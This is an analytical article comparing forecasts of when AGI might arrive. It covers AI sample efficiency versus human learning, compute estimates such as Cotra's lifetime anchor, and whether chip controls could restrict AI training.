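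Commenters on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* thought this estimate was far too low. One pointed out that a card can read only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so a model with as many connections as the brain would need about 100 cards. An engineer who works on AI chips put the brain's connections at 68 terabytes and estimated that running such a model would take 960 data-centre chips, or perhaps $50 million of equipment. Byrnes replied that a program needn't copy the brain synapse by synapse, and that counting synapses may overstate the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The disagreement is hard to settle while nobody knows what the cortex computes.

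Training needs more computing power than running the finished system. Byrnes expects it to take a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. A gaming card running at full speed would need nearly eight years, much longer than the many months he allows for. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do it in about three weeks, and he thinks researchers would use a similar setup.

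### Bouchard: a long wait

Bouchard starts from the same gap and reasons as follows:

1. General intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience.
2. AI learns thousands of times more slowly than people.
3. More data and computing power can't make up the difference.
4. Nobody knows how to close the gap, and progress in basic research is unpredictable.
5. AGI is therefore far away.

AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, is part of the evidence that AI learns slowly. Bouchard counts 60,000 years of play for AlphaStar and a generous 23 years of continuous practice for a professional player, a ratio of more than 2,500. Even with the lower estimate of 13,300 years for AlphaStar, the ratio is about 570. Bouchard argues that more data won't help where few recordings exist, as with psychotherapy sessions, or where the task keeps changing. Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's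 win rate stopped improving because the few opponents at its level had learned how to beat it.

Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, which is much more confident than the premises allow. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also by Bouchard, says it is impossible to tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away, because no one can predict basic research. If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, it is hard to see how anyone could be so confident that none will happen for seven years. The same paper also claims that language models have made no progress on data efficiency or generalisation. GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar games contradicts this, at least for short games with fixed rules.

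### Two forecasts without a missing breakthrough

The essay that Byrnes answered attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, such as comparing an adult's 30 hours of driving lessons with the training of a network that starts with random weights. Its author expects known methods to close most of the rest, including world models, replay, synthetic data and better continual learning. Since these methods use extra computation to learn more from each example, the author thinks that training AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card.

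The claim about computation is only a tendency, and the essay gives a counterexample. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on patterns produced by simple random rules on a grid, which contain no language. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did. This saved both data and computation. But the saving is small, and nobody has shown that such savings add up to a factor of 1,000.

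Patel thinks the gap is large, but that inefficient training is good enough for common tasks. He doesn't expect AI to do work that presents new problems every day until someone solves sample efficiency. The table shows the main premise on which each pair differs.

| Pair | Where they differ |
| --- | --- |
| Byrnes and Bouchard | Whether one fairly simple discovery would be enough, or several separate problems remain |
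| Byrnes and the essay | Whether much better learning has to cost more computation |
| Bouchard and the essay | Whether closing the gap takes new science or a combination of known methods |
| Byrnes and Patel | Whether language models can lead to AGI |
| Bouchard and Patel | Whether wasteful learning can automate much valuable work |
| Patel and the essay | How large the gap is once the comparison is fair |

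Byrnes's and Bouchard's forecasts are closer than they seem, since AGI in 2045 would be consistent with both. They disagree more about how much warning there would be than about when AGI would arrive. The essay originally called their conclusions nearly opposite, but its author reworded this after Byrnes objected.

### Controlling AI through its hardware

Governments can try to limit AI by restricting or monitoring advanced chips, because training a leading model takes a large data centre. Byrnes thinks this would barely help against the kind of AI he expects, because tens of thousands of groups could afford to train it once the algorithm was known, and researchers could find the algorithm through small experiments that no regulator would notice. If the engineer's estimate is closer, a regulator would be looking for about a thousand data-centre chips in one place, which would be far easier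 to find than a gaming computer. How well chip controls would work therefore depends more on the brain's computing needs than on the number of words a child hears.

The essay concludes that controlling chips would still be an effective way to restrict training. Its author is less sure about restricting the use of trained models, since developers often compress what a large training run has learned into a small model that might fit on a gaming graphics card. Once someone had copied the weights, chip rules would do little to limit the model's use.

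On Patel's account, restricting chips would slow the automation of common work, because that automation depends on enormous training runs. Restrictions might have much less effect after a breakthrough in sample efficiency, unless the new method also used a lot of computation. Bouchard's premises suggest that a chip shortage would hold back today's products without much affecting the date of AGI, because a lack of chips is not what prevents AGI.

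A reader of Byrnes's argument worried that limits on compute could backfire by pushing laboratories to look for more efficient algorithms. This is a serious risk if Byrnes is right that there is an algorithm that needs very little compute. If the essay is right instead, the laboratories would soon find that the more sample-efficient methods also needed the chips they couldn't get.

### Using AI to close the gap

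The leading laboratories hope that automated researchers will solve sample efficiency. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) observes that the industry has narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. The "natural inference", he writes, is that superintelligence in every field will follow soon after AI research is automated.

Bouchard considers it circular to rely on AI to discover how to learn from little data, because people must first invent an AI system that can invent. Research changes constantly and offers few examples to learn from, so a system that can't already learn from little data can't do research as people do, and therefore can't make that discovery.

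Using AI to find a better learning method isn't circular, because much of the work doesn't require the ability that the method would provide. The work is often repetitive and easy to check. A program can train a small model on a fixed amount of text, measure its loss on new text, change the method and try again thousands of times. AI systems that learn inefficiently do well under these conditions. People can also choose the questions and interpret the results, as they do now. This approach could still fail, because a method that works best on 200 million tokens may not work on a trillion, and lasting skill at a job takes much longer to measure than loss. Patel leaves open whether AI systems without human sample efficiency could solve the remaining problems.

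Another reply is that automated researchers may not need to solve sample efficiency. Byrnes describes an AI that has to run a restaurant. He says people who expect language models to reach AGI imagine collecting emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for practice, which no human owner has needed. He objects that gathering such data is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible. A simulator can't reproduce the undocumented habits of a particular neighbourhood. One of his critics answered that people would probably build training material for themselves too if one person's training could benefit millions of copies. If AI could build that material quickly for each new job, its slow learning would matter less.

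### What cognitive scientists expected in 2017

Forecasts about AGI can't be scored yet, but some older predictions based on human learning can. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman listed abilities they thought machines would need in order to learn as people do. They expected AI would have to go beyond the engineering trends of the time to acquire these abilities, but they didn't insist that programmers build them in by hand.

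One example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's program practised for about 924 hours and the human tester for two, but the program scored less than a tenth as much. A person can also switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, without relearning the game.

The table compares their main ingredients with the systems described earlier.

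| Ingredient | Built in by designers | Emerged in training | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intuitive physics | Objects and collisions in Tsividis's game player | Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft | Reliable open-ended work by robots |
| Intuitive psychology (understanding others' goals and beliefs) | Goals of other characters in Tsividis's player | Some understanding of people, from text | Learning one person's taste on the job |
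| Compositionality (making new ideas from familiar parts) | The language for Tsividis's game theories | Deeply nested sentences, programs in an invented language | Reliable use of deep new concepts |
| Causal models | The form of the theories in Tsividis's player | Astra's programs for predicting a game | The same skill in long, messy projects |
| Learning to learn | None of the systems above | In-context learning | Lasting transfer to new fields |
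| Planning with a model | Search in EfficientZero V2 | Written plans in reasoning models | Easy switching between coarse and fine steps |

The list described well what capable systems would be able to do, but was less useful for predicting how they would learn to do it. Most of the progress in language models came without hand-built theories of objects or minds. *Scaling hypothesis* describes the rival view that simple networks trained on varied enough experience at a large enough scale learn useful assumptions and become much more sample-efficient. In-context learning fits this prediction well. But the emergence of an ability doesn't mean that scale alone produced it, as Claude Opus 4.6's poor play on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

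Agent57 eventually beat the human score on Frostbite, but people did better than EfficientZero V2 and every other reinforcement learning program in the same two-hour comparison. The 2017 complaint still applies to networks that start from scratch.

### The lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used biology to forecast transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her forecast treats computing power as a key bottleneck. Cotra made six estimates of the computation needed for training, each based on a different comparison. Her "lifetime anchor" assumed that training would take about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^24 operations in a billion seconds (about 32 years).

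Cotra set the median for this anchor much higher, at about 10^28, partly because the machines people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, in part because existing models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Byrnes rejected this reason, since an algorithm like the brain's should be about as sample-efficient as the brain. He took the gap as a sign that current models use the wrong algorithm.

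GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the unadjusted figure, without producing transformative AI. This is evidence against the simplest version of the anchor, in which today's methods need only as much computation as a human brain performs during childhood. The result is consistent with the adjusted median, which is 500 times GPT-4's total, and with the view of Byrnes, who never expected today's methods to work.

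Even a correct estimate of total compute would not determine how long training takes. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of an AI that each spend an hour on a different experience, such as reading about trucks or building a sandcastle. If the copies can't merge what they learned into one model, more chips won't shorten training much. Byrnes cautiously assumed in the post that they can't. In 2025 he expected training to take perhaps two weeks, which would compress a 20-year upbringing about 520-fold.

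*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox, found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This is her best-documented error, and it had little to do with how she compared AI to humans. A forecast can therefore choose the right biological comparison and still get the date wrong.

### How much a few cases can prove

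These cases give a mixed record. Lake and his colleagues chose a useful list of abilities but underestimated mainstream methods. The lifetime anchor remains undecided, and ARC Prize wrongly predicted that people would keep using fewer actions than machines in its games. Four cases would be too few to judge by even if all of them had clear results, because guessing by coin toss would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time.

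The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember famous papers and forget the many comparisons that led nowhere. Some of the predictions are also vague. "Causal models" could cover anything from a two-line rule about yellow squares to a theory of disease, so how much progress a judge finds depends largely on how strict they are.

Future results could help distinguish these forecasts. A method that gave AI lasting skills with a hundredth of both the data and the computation would strongly support Byrnes's forecast. The essay predicts a series of smaller gains, most of them requiring extra computation. If agents still can't learn a changing job after several more years of heavy spending, Bouchard's case will look stronger, and Patel's distinction between common and unusual work will matter for longer.
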